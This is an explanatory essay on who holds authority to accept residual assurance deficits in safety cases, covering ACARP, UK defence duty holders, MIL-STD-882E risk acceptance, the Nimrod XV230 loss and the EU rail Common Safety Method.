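# Who has authority to accept residual assurance deficits in a safety case

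## What does it mean to accept an assurance deficit?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Engineers write them for warships, reactors, oil platforms, railway signals and medical devices, and in some of those fields it is illegal to run the system without one. *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the Ministry of Defence procedure that British defence projects follow, also requires in its definition that the case be "compelling, comprehensible and valid".

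A safety case is usually laid out as a tree of claims. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) uses a hypothetical insulin pump as its example. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. The claims below it are narrower, one for each hazard: that the makers have dealt adequately with the risk of too much insulin, too little insulin, electric shock, infection, or an allergic reaction to the materials. Writers keep splitting claims until each is small enough to rest on a document that a reader can open, such as a test report or a design analysis.

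Any of those documents can mislead. The people who ran a software test may have written test cases that miss part of the requirement, or exercised only some of the code. They may have compared the results with incorrect expected results, or tested an old version by mistake. A report that every test passed may not show any of these problems.

An assurance deficit is a gap in knowledge or evidence that prevents full confidence in a claim made in a safety case. Hawkins and colleagues count any gap that prevents total confidence, so by their definition every real safety case has deficits. Those that remain when the system goes into use are called residual assurance deficits. Accepting one means deciding to proceed despite knowing about it, and answering for that decision. A gap that nobody has noticed can hurt people, but nobody has accepted it. Someone who signs a form that leaves another person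 to answer for the result has not accepted the deficit either.

### Doubt about a claim and the risk itself

Residual risk is the chance and severity of harm that remain after safety measures are in place. Doubt about whether anyone has estimated that chance correctly is separate, though people often accept both with a single signature.

Two insulin pump makers might each estimate one dangerous overdose in ten million hours of use, the first from years of records of pumps in patients' hands and the second from bench tests and a calculation. The estimated residual risk is the same, but any sensible buyer would treat the two pumps differently because the second estimate has weaker evidence behind it. A risk can also be high but well established. Motorcycling is dangerous, and statisticians have very little doubt about how dangerous it is.

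The distinction affects what spending achieves. An alarm or a backup valve lowers the risk. Another test changes what the engineers know, but the patient is safer only if somebody acts on the result. Hawkins and colleagues call deficits blind spots, and give the example of code that must always return a value but has had no control-flow analysis (a check of the paths a program can take). The analysis might confirm that the code never gets stuck in an endless loop, or it might find such a loop. A person who accepts the deficit takes the chance that the analysis would have found one.

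When Hawkins and colleagues wrote, safety case writers normally used a single argument that mixed reasons for thinking a system safe with reasons for trusting those reasons. They included anything that might bear on safety "just in case", so the arguments grew long and rambling. Worse, steps were missing and weak points went unnoticed among all the material.

Their remedy was to write two linked arguments. The safety argument contains only claims about the system, its parts and its hazards. The confidence argument gives the grounds for believing the safety argument, and writers attach it at marked points, wherever the safety argument depends on an assertion. The assertion may be that smaller claims support a larger one, that background information such as the list of hazards is right, or that a piece of evidence shows what it is cited for. At each point, the writers have to persuade a sceptical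 reader that there are grounds for the assertion, that they have identified the remaining deficits, and that those deficits are too small to cause concern.

The pump example applies that last step to mundane doubts. The case relies on a design document, which a commercial word processor might have corrupted. Patients might also have altered their pumps, so that the document no longer describes the device they wear. For each gap, Hawkins and colleagues ask how likely it is that contrary evidence exists and how much of the remaining argument it would weaken. They accept the doubt about the word processor because nobody has reported such a fault in it and tests on the finished pump would expose an error in the document anyway. They accept the doubt about tampering because the pump's own checks would very probably reveal it, there are no reports of it, and the patients are "generally considered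 responsible".

The diagram has a box for the judgement about the character of diabetic patients, but nowhere to record who made it. That matters for a judgement of this kind, though the diagram is a teaching example and nobody should hold it to the standard of a real case.

Hawkins and colleagues' only evidence that the split helps was their own preliminary experience of clearer and shorter arguments, and a clear argument can still be wrong. For settling authority, the split has a narrower benefit that is easier to defend, because it produces a list of known gaps that somebody can sign. The list will be incomplete, since arguing for confidence in every assertion may be impractical in a large case. Hawkins and colleagues recommend that writers concentrate on the assertions that matter most for reducing risk. That is reasonable, but whoever selects those assertions also decides which gaps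 no later signatory will see, and users bear those gaps without anyone having accepted them.

### As confident as reasonably practicable

Hawkins and colleagues give four ways for a team to deal with a gap it has found. The team can redesign the system so that less depends on the doubtful part, limit the conditions in which people use the system, add an independent source of evidence to the safety argument, or do more of the work it has already done, such as wider testing. The University of York's *Managing assurance deficits*, a short guide for safety engineers, has a similar list that ends with accepting the risk that goes with the deficit, but it does not say who accepts it. The guide also lets a team start with tight restrictions and loosen them as it learns more from operation.

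A safety case has to record some accepted deficits, because a team could keep testing forever and gain a little more confidence each year. The team therefore needs a rule for when to stop, and British safety engineers already had a similar rule for reducing risk.

That rule is ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable". It requires the people responsible for a risk to reduce it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. This favours safety, because a measure that costs slightly more than its benefit is still required. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, expects its inspectors to make this judgement case by case when they assess safety cases (*HID's approach to 'As Low As Reasonably Practicable' (ALARP) decisions*, 2025).

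Two papers from 2009 extended the ALARP rule from reducing risk to reducing doubt. *Defence Standard 00-56 Issue 4: Towards Evidence-Based Standards*, by Catherine Menon, Richard Hawkins and John McDermid, discusses a British military safety standard, which the Ministry of Defence has since updated as *Defence Standard 00-056 Part 1 Issue 8*. *Software Safety Assurance: What Is Sufficient?*, by Hawkins and Tim Kelly, addresses the same problem for software. The resulting test, ACARP ("as confident as reasonably practicable"), applies the same criterion to further evidence that ALARP applies to further safety measures.

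It begins by sorting deficits into three classes, which also come from the treatment of risk. An intolerable deficit could affect the claimed level of safety so badly that the team must deal with it whatever the cost. A broadly acceptable deficit could make so little difference that the team may leave it alone. Tolerable deficits fall between these two, and for them the team compares the cost of getting more evidence with the impact of not having it. If the cost is grossly disproportionate to the impact, the deficit may remain.

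The ACARP principle is hard to fault. Hawkins and colleagues kept its core idea in 2011, writing that the effort spent on a deficit should reflect the associated risk, and left the size of that risk to expert judgement. But neither of the 2009 papers identifies who applies the test. An inspector may challenge an operator's view of what is reasonably practicable to reduce a risk, but ACARP was a proposal by engineers and gave no inspector an equivalent role.

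### Ten modes, seven with evidence

The 2009 work gives an example we can use to try the test. A function has ten operating modes, seven of which have supporting evidence. The missing evidence for the other three is the assurance deficit. All the sums of money and percentages that follow are invented.

Suppose a dangerous fault in one of the three modes would cost £30m, counting injuries, repairs and withdrawal from service. Testing all three would cost £0.4m and find 90% of such faults. The expected benefit of testing is then the chance that a fault exists, times 0.9, times £30m.

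| Chance of a dangerous fault | Expected benefit of testing | Cost as a multiple of benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | £0.54m | 0.7 |
| 1% | £0.27m | 1.5 |
| 0.5% | £0.135m | 3.0 |
| 0.1% | £0.027m | 14.8 |

At 2%, the test is worth more than it costs, and the team should run it. At 0.5%, the cost is about three times the benefit, so the decision depends on what counts as grossly disproportionate. Someone who sets the limit at twice the benefit would accept the deficit, while someone who sets it at five times would require the test. If the limit is exactly three times the benefit, the team has to run the test, because the cost is £5,000 below the limit.

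The 2% or 0.5% can hardly come from evidence about the three untested modes, since that evidence is what is missing. Counting the seven tested modes doesn't justify so low a figure either. Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes no prior knowledge of how often modes have faults, gives a 27% chance of a fault in at least one of the other three after seven clean modes out of seven. Nobody should use that figure for software whose modes share most of their code, but the whole reduction from 27% to 2% or 0.5% comes from somebody's judgement about how much the untested modes resemble the tested ones. They may not resemble them much. A team may have left a mode untested because it is awkward to reach or rarely comes up, and faults can survive in such a mode for the same reason.

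The other inputs are also less certain than they appear. The £30m depends on assigning a monetary value to injuries. The calculation counts the full saving from every fault that testing finds but leaves out the cost of repairs. And an engineer who had first classed the deficit as intolerable or broadly acceptable would not have done the calculation at all.

Whoever chooses the probability and the disproportion factor largely decides the outcome. Two competent engineers could have decent reasons for putting the chance of a fault at 2% and at 0.5%, and the one with a delivery date to meet will find the lower figure easier to believe, even in good faith. People argue about who is entitled to choose because the developer pays the £0.4m while others may suffer much of the £30m.

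Acceptance is still needed after the test is run. If the chance of a fault is 2% before testing and tests of the three modes find nothing, the chance falls to about 0.2%, because the tests miss one fault in ten. A second round, equally good and wholly independent of the first, would cost around seven times its expected benefit. Most people would stop testing at that point, and by stopping they would accept a residual assurance deficit.

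The team could also avoid the calculation by locking out the three modes until it has evidence for them. The system would do less, but the team would not have to accept the doubt about those modes. This works only if the lock holds and the users know why it is there.

### Which signature is the acceptance?

People loosely call most of the signatures in a safety case "acceptance", but the Ministry of Defence distinguishes three kinds. All three apply to the safety case report, which summarises the case at a particular date, because the Ministry considers that nobody can approve the body of evidence itself.

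Agreeing a report means stating that it fairly represents the current situation, as far as the signatory knows. Endorsing it means stating that it meets the relevant policy, procedures and good practice. Authorising it means stating that it may be issued and that the signatory accepts responsibility. A software specialist can agree a report that accurately describes the three untested modes out of ten, and still privately think the system should not be used. An auditor can endorse the same report because the team followed every procedure, including the one for recording gaps. Neither has accepted the deficit, and only the person who authorises the report has done anything close to that.

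Even within the Ministry, the terms are not used consistently. The Ministry warns its staff that "endorsement" has a different use in its shipping regulations, where the duty holder (the person or organisation legally or formally responsible for the safety of an activity) does the endorsing. Anyone who reads that a body endorsed a safety case needs to know which definition the writer was using.

Authorising a report also means accepting risk and doubt together. According to the Ministry, the project member with delegated responsibility for safety shows by authorising a report that he or she is satisfied with the progress of the case and accepts the project's safety risks. The Ministry addresses gaps in knowledge elsewhere, where it allows that a project may have to pass a milestone with "incomplete information on some Safety issues". The responsible official may then proceed with caveats,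 such as a ban on using modes eight to ten, but should first work out how to tell the people who need to know, how to enforce the limits, and whether the limits create new dangers or interfere with one another. The Ministry adds that nobody should rush this work because of pressure to reach the milestone. This is close to accepting an assurance deficit as ACARP conceives it, except that the pressure to accept comes from the schedule as well as from cost.

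Even if a safety case concludes that a system is not safe enough, the duty holder can still decide to use it. The case informs that decision, which the duty holder makes within a chain of command for risk that defence has worked out in some detail.

Acceptance by a regulator, a public body that can permit, restrict or stop an activity, is a different act again, and it need not mean that the activity is safe. In British offshore oil and gas, running an installation without an accepted safety case is an offence under the 2005 regulations. Yet HSE's *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, a set of instructions for inspectors, describes acceptance as a matter of professional judgement that "does not mean that the installation is safe". Inspectors decide whether the operator's document contains a reasoned case for health and safety. Where operators have to "demonstrate" something,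 HSE takes the word to mean show rather than prove. Inspectors work from the case and any clarifications and amendments the operator supplies. They verify none of this material at this stage, which is why HSE treats an intentionally misleading case as a serious contravention.

Those instructions belong to the 2005 regulations. According to HSE's *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)(Safety Case etc) Regulations 2015* (2015), newer regulations have applied to oil and gas operations in external waters since 19 July 2015. The older instructions are still good evidence that a regulator can mean much less than "safe" by "accepted".

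Such acceptance can still be meaningful. HSE's inspectors may find a case deficient because the operator's assessment of major hazards is too poor to support decisions, or because further measures to reduce risk are reasonably practicable. To reach the second finding, an inspector, who does not work for the company that pays for the tests, must form her own view of likelihood and proportion, the two inputs that settled the ten-mode example.

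Her power is a veto, though. It lets her stop an activity but not order it to go ahead. The operator cannot lawfully run the platform if HSE withholds acceptance, but must still decide whether to start if HSE accepts. Giving permission also does not make the regulator responsible for safety. The Ministry of Defence, for example, tells its projects that they keep that responsibility when they comply with a regulator. Offshore, operators and owners must arrange for independent competent persons to check the parts of an installation on which safety depends. Under the 2005 regulations, those persons have no duties of their own, and the duty to run an effective checking scheme stays with the operator or owner.

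It can therefore be true that the regulator accepted the safety case even though no official has formed a view on the three untested modes. The same applies to statements that the independent assessor signed it off or that the board reviewed it. Under any regime, finding out who accepted a deficit requires answering five questions.

1. Who proposes that the deficit can stand? This is usually the team that wrote the case, and it usually supplies the first estimate of the probability as well.
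2. Who checks the proposal? It matters whether the checker examines the system or only the paperwork, and who pays for the work.
3. Who can veto it? An adviser whom the project may overrule has no veto, however senior the adviser is.
4. Who decides to proceed? There should be a name or an office here, and a date.
5. Who answers for the harm if the missing evidence turns out to have been bad news? If this is someone other than the person who decided to proceed, the decision came cheap.

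## Who accepts the remaining doubt in defence?

In British defence, named people in the chain of command decide whether to proceed. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Safety Function Operating Model* (1 September 2026) describes the current arrangement. The Ministry can appoint duty holders for high-risk military activities, and it tries to ensure that whoever answers for a risk also has the authority and money to reduce it.

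### Four duty holders and a minister

An activity under this arrangement has four duty holders. The delivery duty holder supervises it from day to day, and the operating duty holder provides senior management oversight. The senior duty holder, above them, is typically the chief of a military command such as the Royal Air Force. These three accept their appointments in writing. The executive duty holder, at the top, has the role because they lead one of the Ministry's four main areas. The four leaders are the Chief of the Defence Staff, the Permanent Secretary (the Ministry's most senior civil servant), the National Armaments Director and the Chief of Defence Nuclear. They act as executive duty holders only for specific activities, and answer for safety in everything else in their areas under letters of delegation.

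A duty holder must ensure that risk is both ALARP and tolerable, which the Ministry distinguishes from acceptable. A tolerable risk is one that society will live with to secure some benefit, confident that the risk is worth taking and properly controlled. Read strictly, this definition rules out a risk that nobody understands, however low the estimate, because nobody could have that confidence. But the Ministry sets no test for how much confidence is enough, and its rules for escalating a decision refer only to the risk.

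People manage a risk at the lowest appropriate level, with money they already have. A senior leader who lacks the means to make it ALARP and tolerable must escalate it without delaying to look for money locally. The Ministry also expects managers to rebalance their own priorities before they escalate, so someone has to judge when rebalancing is delaying escalation.

A risk goes to the Secretary of State for Defence if nobody can make it ALARP and tolerable, if it is a societal risk (broadly, harm to many people at once) or if it is a material risk to life. The leader of the area normally refers it. If there is no time for that, the leader's direct subordinate may go straight to the Secretary of State, and must tell the leader and the Ministry's director of safety.

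The activity should then stop, unless there is "an overwhelming and previously ministerially endorsed operational imperative". A commander therefore cannot decide alone that military necessity justifies continuing. But because the endorsement has to come first, the minister may not have known about the particular danger when giving it. For example, a minister might approve a series of patrols in March, and an engineer might find a fuel leak in June. If the patrols continue while the leak is being reported to ministers, the duty holder is relying on an earlier decision about the value of the patrols, before any minister has decided whether to accept the risk from the leak.

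Neither the Defence Safety Committee nor the Ministry's executive committee accepts the remaining doubt in a safety case. The Permanent Secretary chairs the Defence Safety Committee, whose members include the service chiefs, safety officials and an independent adviser. It can challenge senior leaders, commission detailed reviews and settle contentious questions of safety policy, but it does not decide how to reduce the risk of a particular activity or who should pay. When several areas have to reorder their priorities together, the executive committee makes that decision.

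The Defence Safety Authority regulates, checks and investigates. It writes the defence safety regulations and manages waivers from them. According to the Ministry of Defence's procedure for safety cases, its sanctions range from a corrective action report to removing the approvals that people need to operate equipment, which gives it a strong veto. But the Authority does not accept risk for anybody, and it is not independent of the department as an outside regulator would be. Its director general acts on behalf of the Secretary of State, who is also the last person to whom a duty holder can take a risk. If an area objects to a proposed regulation, the Permanent Secretary takes up the dispute and may pass it to ministers.

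### Going ahead with information missing

The two papers that proposed ACARP left open who should decide that a team has enough evidence. Under the Ministry of Defence's SMP12 procedure, the project makes that decision. It takes advice from competent people inside and outside the team, then judges when the case is robust enough to stop further analysis.

A project that is not yet at that point can still pass a milestone with caveats on how people may use the system. The Ministry also wants the project to plan carefully how it will remove those caveats, through reviews and the normal approvals. This matters because a temporary caveat, such as a ban on flying in icing conditions, can last for years, and by the time somebody wants to lift it, the engineers who knew what evidence was missing may have left.

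SMP12 also sets out how to escalate doubt. If a project cannot produce a robust enough argument because it lacks resources or information, the senior managers and commanding officers concerned should be told and given a recommended remedy. If the problem persists, the project or its independent safety auditor should ask the relevant defence regulator for advice and help with arbitration. This process is weaker than the one for high risk, which is compulsory and ends with a minister. It gives senior people advice but does not require the project to stop.

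The two routes differ slightly even for risk. Under SMP12, last revised in 2024, a risk that remains "Unacceptable" after every practicable measure goes to officers at two-star level, the rank of a major-general. They resolve it with the user and the duty holder, and must record in writing the circumstances in which exposure is acceptable, and why. Under the 2026 operating model, a risk that nobody can make tolerable goes to the Secretary of State. The newer document presumably prevails, but a team using only SMP12 could seek a decision several ranks too low.

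The person with delegated authority may also reject specialist advice, including advice from independent auditors and the original manufacturer, but must then justify doing so in a written argument with clear evidence. The record must show who reviewed the advice and what they did about it, and the decision-maker must consider the combined effect of all the advice on the safety argument. If advisers keep raising the same concern and the project keeps discounting it, a more senior safety official must endorse the written argument, and in some cases someone more senior still must do so. Advisers therefore have no veto, but they can make a warning laborious to ignore. If they have read the safety case, that is probably the right amount of power for people who aren't accountable for the result.

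The project also keeps its responsibility for safety when a regulator approves the case, although the Ministry counts compliance with regulations as evidence of good practice. This makes practical sense because the project chose the design, ran the tests and knows which ones it cancelled, while the regulator sees the case the project submits. If approval shifted the responsibility, a project would gain by telling the regulator as little as possible.

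Military aviation goes further than the general procedure by treating doubt as a separate subject. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, which is guidance for anyone who operates aircraft on the British military register, lists "confidence" as one of five parts of a safety case. The owner of the case has to justify relying on the argument and the evidence. Reviewers ask the owner to list any controls that seem weak, say how critical they are, and explain why the operator can tolerate them. An independent reviewer, free from undue commercial, peer or rank pressure, should also review the case, though the operator chooses the reviewer.

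The official responsible for buying an aircraft owns its safety case at first, and the operating duty holder takes it over before the aircraft enters service. Test flying has a separate case with its own owner, because test crews work in controlled conditions and can safely fly an aircraft that is less well understood. The handover has to leave time for extra tests. When the evidence has been poor, the new owner often ends up with restrictions on what the aircraft can do. The Military Aviation Authority's manual describes this pattern, which suggests that buyers had been leaving doubt for operators to deal with.

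### The American ladder

In the United States, who accepts a risk depends more closely on its estimated level. Under *MIL-STD-882E*, the system safety standard that the Department of Defense issued in 2012, engineers rate each hazard for severity and probability, then use a matrix to convert the two ratings into a risk level. A programme manager accepts low and medium risks. The programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, accepts serious risks. The component acquisition executive, who is in charge of buying for a whole military department, accepts high risks.

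A user representative must formally concur before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. The representative is a command that speaks for the system's future users or, in trials, the command responsible for the people exposed. It acts through someone of equal standing to the official who accepts the risk. In effect, this gives the users' side a veto over the top two risk levels, although commanders exercise it rather than the crews.

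In August 2025 the Pentagon ordered an end to the joint requirements process, through which the standard expects the services to designate user representatives for new systems. That November, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that portfolio acquisition executives would replace programme executive officers. Presumably the new executives inherit the power to accept serious risks, and high risks stay with the component acquisition executive. Anyone who signs during the changeover should still be able to produce a written delegation, because the standard gives the power to an office that is being replaced.

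The larger difficulty is that the estimate determines who signs. For a hazard that could kill someone, the matrix and the example probabilities in the standard's appendix give the following result.

| Estimated chance over the life of one item | Risk level | Who accepts it | User concurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 or more | High | Component acquisition executive | Required |
| From 1 in a million to just under 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Programme executive officer | Required |
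| Under 1 in a million | Medium | Programme manager | Not required |

An engineer who revises the estimated chance of an accident from one in 800,000 to one in 1.2 million may have changed only an assumption, and little about the aircraft. But the estimate is now below one in a million, so the programme manager can accept the risk without asking the executive or the user. Operating experience can't show which figure is right. After n aircraft-lifetimes without an accident, the 95% upper limit on the chance of one is about 3/n, so showing that the chance is below one in a million would take some three million aircraft-lifetimes, and air forces own only hundreds or thousands of aircraft. The figure therefore has to come from analysis and judgement, which the programme manager's own staff and contractors usually supply.

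A ladder of this kind therefore works badly when the doubt is about the risk level itself. Someone unsure whether a hazard is medium or high is also unsure who may sign for it, and the easiest way to resolve both questions is to settle on medium. One fix would be to choose the signatory by the worst level that the evidence leaves credible. An estimate of one in two million that could plausibly be one in 5,000 would then go to the executive, and the programme manager could regain the authority to sign by paying for better evidence.

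*MIL-STD-882E* has a similar rule for software. Engineers rank software by how much control it has over a hazard and how bad the outcome could be. For the top rank, the team must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. If the team does not complete this work, it must record the software's contribution to the risk as high. The programme manager must then either fund the work or prepare a case for somebody to accept a high risk. Missing evidence therefore moves the decision to a more senior level without anyone having to estimate how likely a fault is.

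This is the best idea in either country's rules for dealing with an assurance deficit, but it depends on whether the team did the work, and a team can complete every task without learning much. It also merges doubt with risk again, so an executive who sees "high" on the form needs to ask whether the engineers found a danger or never looked for one. The first calls for a redesign, while the second may need only a few months of testing.

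Both countries' rules also assume that every hazard has a level, but many hazards had none in the safety case for an aircraft that the Royal Air Force lost in 2006.

### Nimrod XV230

Nimrod XV230, a maritime reconnaissance aircraft, was the first of its type to enter service with the RAF, in 1969. On 2 September 2006 it was on a mission over Helmand Province in Afghanistan. Within 90 seconds of finishing air-to-air refuelling, the crew had two warnings, one of fire and one of smoke or hydraulic mist. They began their emergency drills and turned for Kandahar, but the fire was in a part of the lower fuselage that they could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. Six minutes after the first fire warning, a Harrier pilot saw the aircraft explode at about 3,000 feet. All 14 people on board died.

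The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate the wider causes, and he published *The Nimrod Review* (2009) after a two-year inquiry. Its executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, traces the fire to fuel that reached a very hot air duct. Designers installed the duct in about 1969 and extended the system in about 1979. A permanent refuelling modification in about 1989 added a new way for fuel to escape.

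The Ministry had required safety cases for military aircraft since September 2002. The Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the extract in *Normalisation of deviance* (London Review of Books). Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". He concluded that if the people involved had done it with proper care, they would have found the fire risk and dealt with it, and Nimrod XV230 would not have been lost.

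BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases. It left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". These figures overlap, because H73, the fire hazard at the duct, was both. Many of the open hazards had only a vague recommendation for further work. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave its customer the impression that the job was complete, and by the review's account it deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left in this state.

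QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser but never clarified what that role involved. It sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical meeting, asked no intelligent questions, and later signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

The customer was the Nimrod Integrated Project Team, the group in the Ministry that looked after the aircraft. The team had given the project to a relatively junior person without enough supervision, and had not properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the case. It signed off without reading the reports carefully. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) says the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The team then carried out the third phase itself, working through the outstanding hazards and classing H73 as "Tolerable"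 on grounds that the review found "manifestly inadequate, flawed and unrealistic".

It is hard to say that anyone accepted the deficits at the handover. BAE Systems knew about the gaps but had no authority to accept them for the Ministry. The project team had the authority but did not know how large the gaps were, partly through its own fault. QinetiQ's signature made things worse because it seemed to give the team a second opinion, when QinetiQ had signed without reading the case.

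The later decision on H73 comes closer to acceptance. Somebody looked at the hazard and gave it a risk level, and the fleet kept flying. A rule that sent high risks to a minister would not have helped, because the "Tolerable" rating kept the decision within the team. Nobody was likely to ask the users either. Nobody at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, helped draw up the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. An American-style rule on user concurrence would have required their agreement only if somebody had already rated the hazard as serious.

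The Nimrod safety case was poor largely because most of those involved thought the aircraft was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying, so they treated the case as paperwork. That record was real evidence, but Nimrods had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, and they were now older and working harder. In November 2004, between the handover and the completion of the case, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. According to the review, this should have been a "wake up call".

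The people who signed also worked in an organisation under strain. From 1998 the Ministry went through repeated reorganisations, and its logistics organisation had a target of cutting costs by 20% in five years. Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, described so many committees and so much complexity that it was hard to tell who was responsible for what. He also thought decisions and budgets had moved away from the people who knew the aircraft best.

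### Disputes over the findings

Enemy presence cut short the investigation of the crash site, and most of the wreckage later disappeared. Investigators had photographs and recovered recording equipment, but the lack of physical evidence left room for argument about the cause. An RAF board of inquiry had thought that fuel escaped either during refuelling or from a leaking coupling or pipe. Haddon-Cave judged that it most likely overflowed during refuelling. BAE Systems responded that the cause "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. QinetiQ said that it wanted time to digest the report and would learn from it.

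BAE Systems may be right about the cause, but the criticism that it left hazard H73 open and misled its customer does not depend on where the fuel came from. Both leading explanations end with fuel on the same hot duct, which H73 covered. Haddon-Cave also accused the company of being "in denial" throughout his inquiry, according to a press report preserved by News Sniffer, *RAF Nimrod air crash investigation delivers devastating verdict*.

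The officer who had led the project team gave evidence at the inquest in 2008, before the review appeared. According to a BBC story copied into the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*, he said that there had been a mistake in the hazard assessment and that, with later knowledge, the team would not have passed the Nimrod as safe to fly. That argument holds only for what the team could not have known at the time, but H73 was listed as open in reports the team had not read carefully.

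Haddon-Cave also disagreed with the coroner, who settled on a different source of fuel, said that the Ministry had a "cavalier approach to safety", and recommended grounding the fleet until the Ministry had made certain repairs. Haddon-Cave thought the remark unjustified, because he saw failures of structure, culture and procedure where the coroner saw indifference. He thought the recommendation came from a misunderstanding of ALARP. Both men examined the case after the accident, with far more information than the people who signed in 2004, and still disagreed about whether the aircraft should fly. Nimrods continued to fly because a coroner has no power to order a grounding.

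### What changed after Nimrod

The Ministry accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations, according to Haddon-Cave's December 2009 statement, *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009). It set up the Military Aviation Authority on 1 April 2010 as an independent regulator within defence and appointed aviation duty holders at several levels. Letters of authority now had to make clear that a person who delegates airworthiness authority remains responsible for it.

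The Ministry departed from two of Haddon-Cave's proposals about who should hold the decision. He wanted the new regulator to take over authority for releasing aircraft into service. Bob Ainsworth, the Defence Secretary, left that authority with the chiefs of the individual services, with the regulator providing assurance. Haddon-Cave also wanted the regulator to own a single "Risk Case" for each type of aircraft, a name meant to stop people from assuming safety at the outset. Today the operating duty holder owns the case, and people still call it a safety case. The later arrangement looks better on ownership, because a regulator that owned the case would be assessing its own work, and the operator would again be relying on somebody else's safety argument.

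The MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* recorded in 2012 that the Ministry had completed most of the structural changes the panel examined. Duty holders told the panel that they understood their responsibilities, but the panel found that the responsibilities of duty holders and the organisations supporting them still needed clarifying. It also found that the new authority had never been fully staffed. The audit is fair evidence that the posts and letters exist, but weaker evidence that duty holders make better decisions, which an audit two years after the reforms could hardly have shown. The regulator later reported that its audits had found a poor understanding of how to develop and use a robust safety case. It also reported that the cases were too often stores of evidence with no argument connecting the contents, which was close to Haddon-Cave's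 original complaint.

In *Ministers should always be ultimately accountable*, an early *Spectator* comment on Ainsworth's reform plan, Blackburn objected that accountability appeared to end with the assistant chiefs of staff, although ministers had made the final decision to keep the Nimrod flying. The 2026 operating model meets much of that objection, because the Secretary of State is now accountable to Parliament for defence safety and is the final point of escalation for a risk that nobody below can make tolerable. However, a hazard reaches the minister only if somebody further down recognises how bad it might be, and the Nimrod team had classed H73 as tolerable.

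## Who accepts it on the railways?

On European railways, the company proposing a change decides whether the remaining doubt about safety is small enough to accept. If the change is significant, the company must first appoint an independent assessor, but it can disagree with the assessor's report and go ahead with the change.

The rule comes from *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), better known as the Common Safety Method for risk evaluation and assessment. Britain kept an amended version after leaving the European Union. The Office of Rail and Road (ORR), Britain's railway regulator, publishes a guide to that version, *Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment* (2023).

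### The proposer and the assessor

The method covers technical, operational and organisational changes. The organisation making the change is called the proposer. This is usually a train operator or an infrastructure manager (the company that runs the track and signals), but it can be a maintenance firm or a manufacturer.

A train operator that wants new software for its doors first decides whether the change affects safety and, if so, whether it is significant. The regulation sets six criteria for significance: how bad a failure could be, how novel the change is, how complex it is, whether it can be monitored, whether it can be reversed, and whether recent smaller changes add up to a large one. ORR treats novelty and complexity as measures of "uncertainty of outcome", which the company proposing the change weighs together with the consequence of failure. Uncertainty is therefore a separate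 factor in the decision, unlike in the American military's risk matrix.

The operator applies this test to itself, though. Under ORR's guidance, it may reasonably call a change not significant if it is confident that it has found all the hazards that matter and that controlling them will be straightforward. An overconfident operator can therefore wrongly decide that it doesn't need an assessor. Even when there is an assessor, they don't have to review that decision, and the operator only has to record its reasons. The operator may also decide early. In written answers to a webinar audience, the Safety and Reliability Society (SaRS, 2021) advised that a preliminary risk assessment should be enough for the decision, but that the proposer might need to revise it as the design develops.

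For a significant change, the proposer must identify the hazards and show that each is acceptable by following a recognised code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one that has a good record, or estimating the risk explicitly. If a failure of electronic equipment could lead directly to an accident with multiple deaths, a proposer who quantifies the risk need not reduce it further after demonstrating a rate of no more than one failure in a billion operating hours. By the rule of thumb used earlier for aircraft, demonstrating that rate from experience would take three billion hours without a failure, or 600 years for a thousand trains that each run 5,000 hours a year. Proposers therefore rely on analysis of the design, and some doubt will remain.

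The assessor, or assessment body, examines how the proposer applied the process and the results. According to the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA, 2022), the assessor must be separate from the design, risk assessment, manufacture, operation and maintenance of the system. The assessor then judges whether the safety requirements are adequate and the residual risk is acceptable. Its findings go into a safety assessment report, which must also describe the assessor's work, any breaches it found and its recommendations. ERA's *Recommendation For Use 02 for AsBos* (2023), a template for these reports, also reminds assessors to document any limitations.

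Article 15 of the regulation makes the proposer "responsible for determining if and how to take into account the conclusions" of the report. The proposer must justify and document any disagreement. Under article 16, the proposer then signs a declaration that "all identified hazards and associated risks are controlled to an acceptable level". The regulation defines safety acceptance as a status the proposer gives to the change.

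If the assessor reports that nobody tested the doors in freezing rain, the operator can run the test, or it can write down why it thinks the test is unnecessary, sign the declaration and put the train into service. The declaration covers only identified hazards and need not include how confident anyone is about them. Three of the five questions about acceptance have the same answer here, because the operator proposes acceptance, decides on it and answers for the harm. Neither article names an office within the company, so a chief executive or a project manager might sign, whereas defence is much stricter about who can.

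### What a regulator can refuse

ORR can refuse three relevant kinds of permission. A main-line train operator needs a safety certificate, an infrastructure manager needs a safety authorisation, and some new or upgraded trains and fixed equipment need an authorisation for placing in service. The first two concern how a company manages safety in general. Only the authorisation for placing in service concerns a particular change, and a significant change may not need one.

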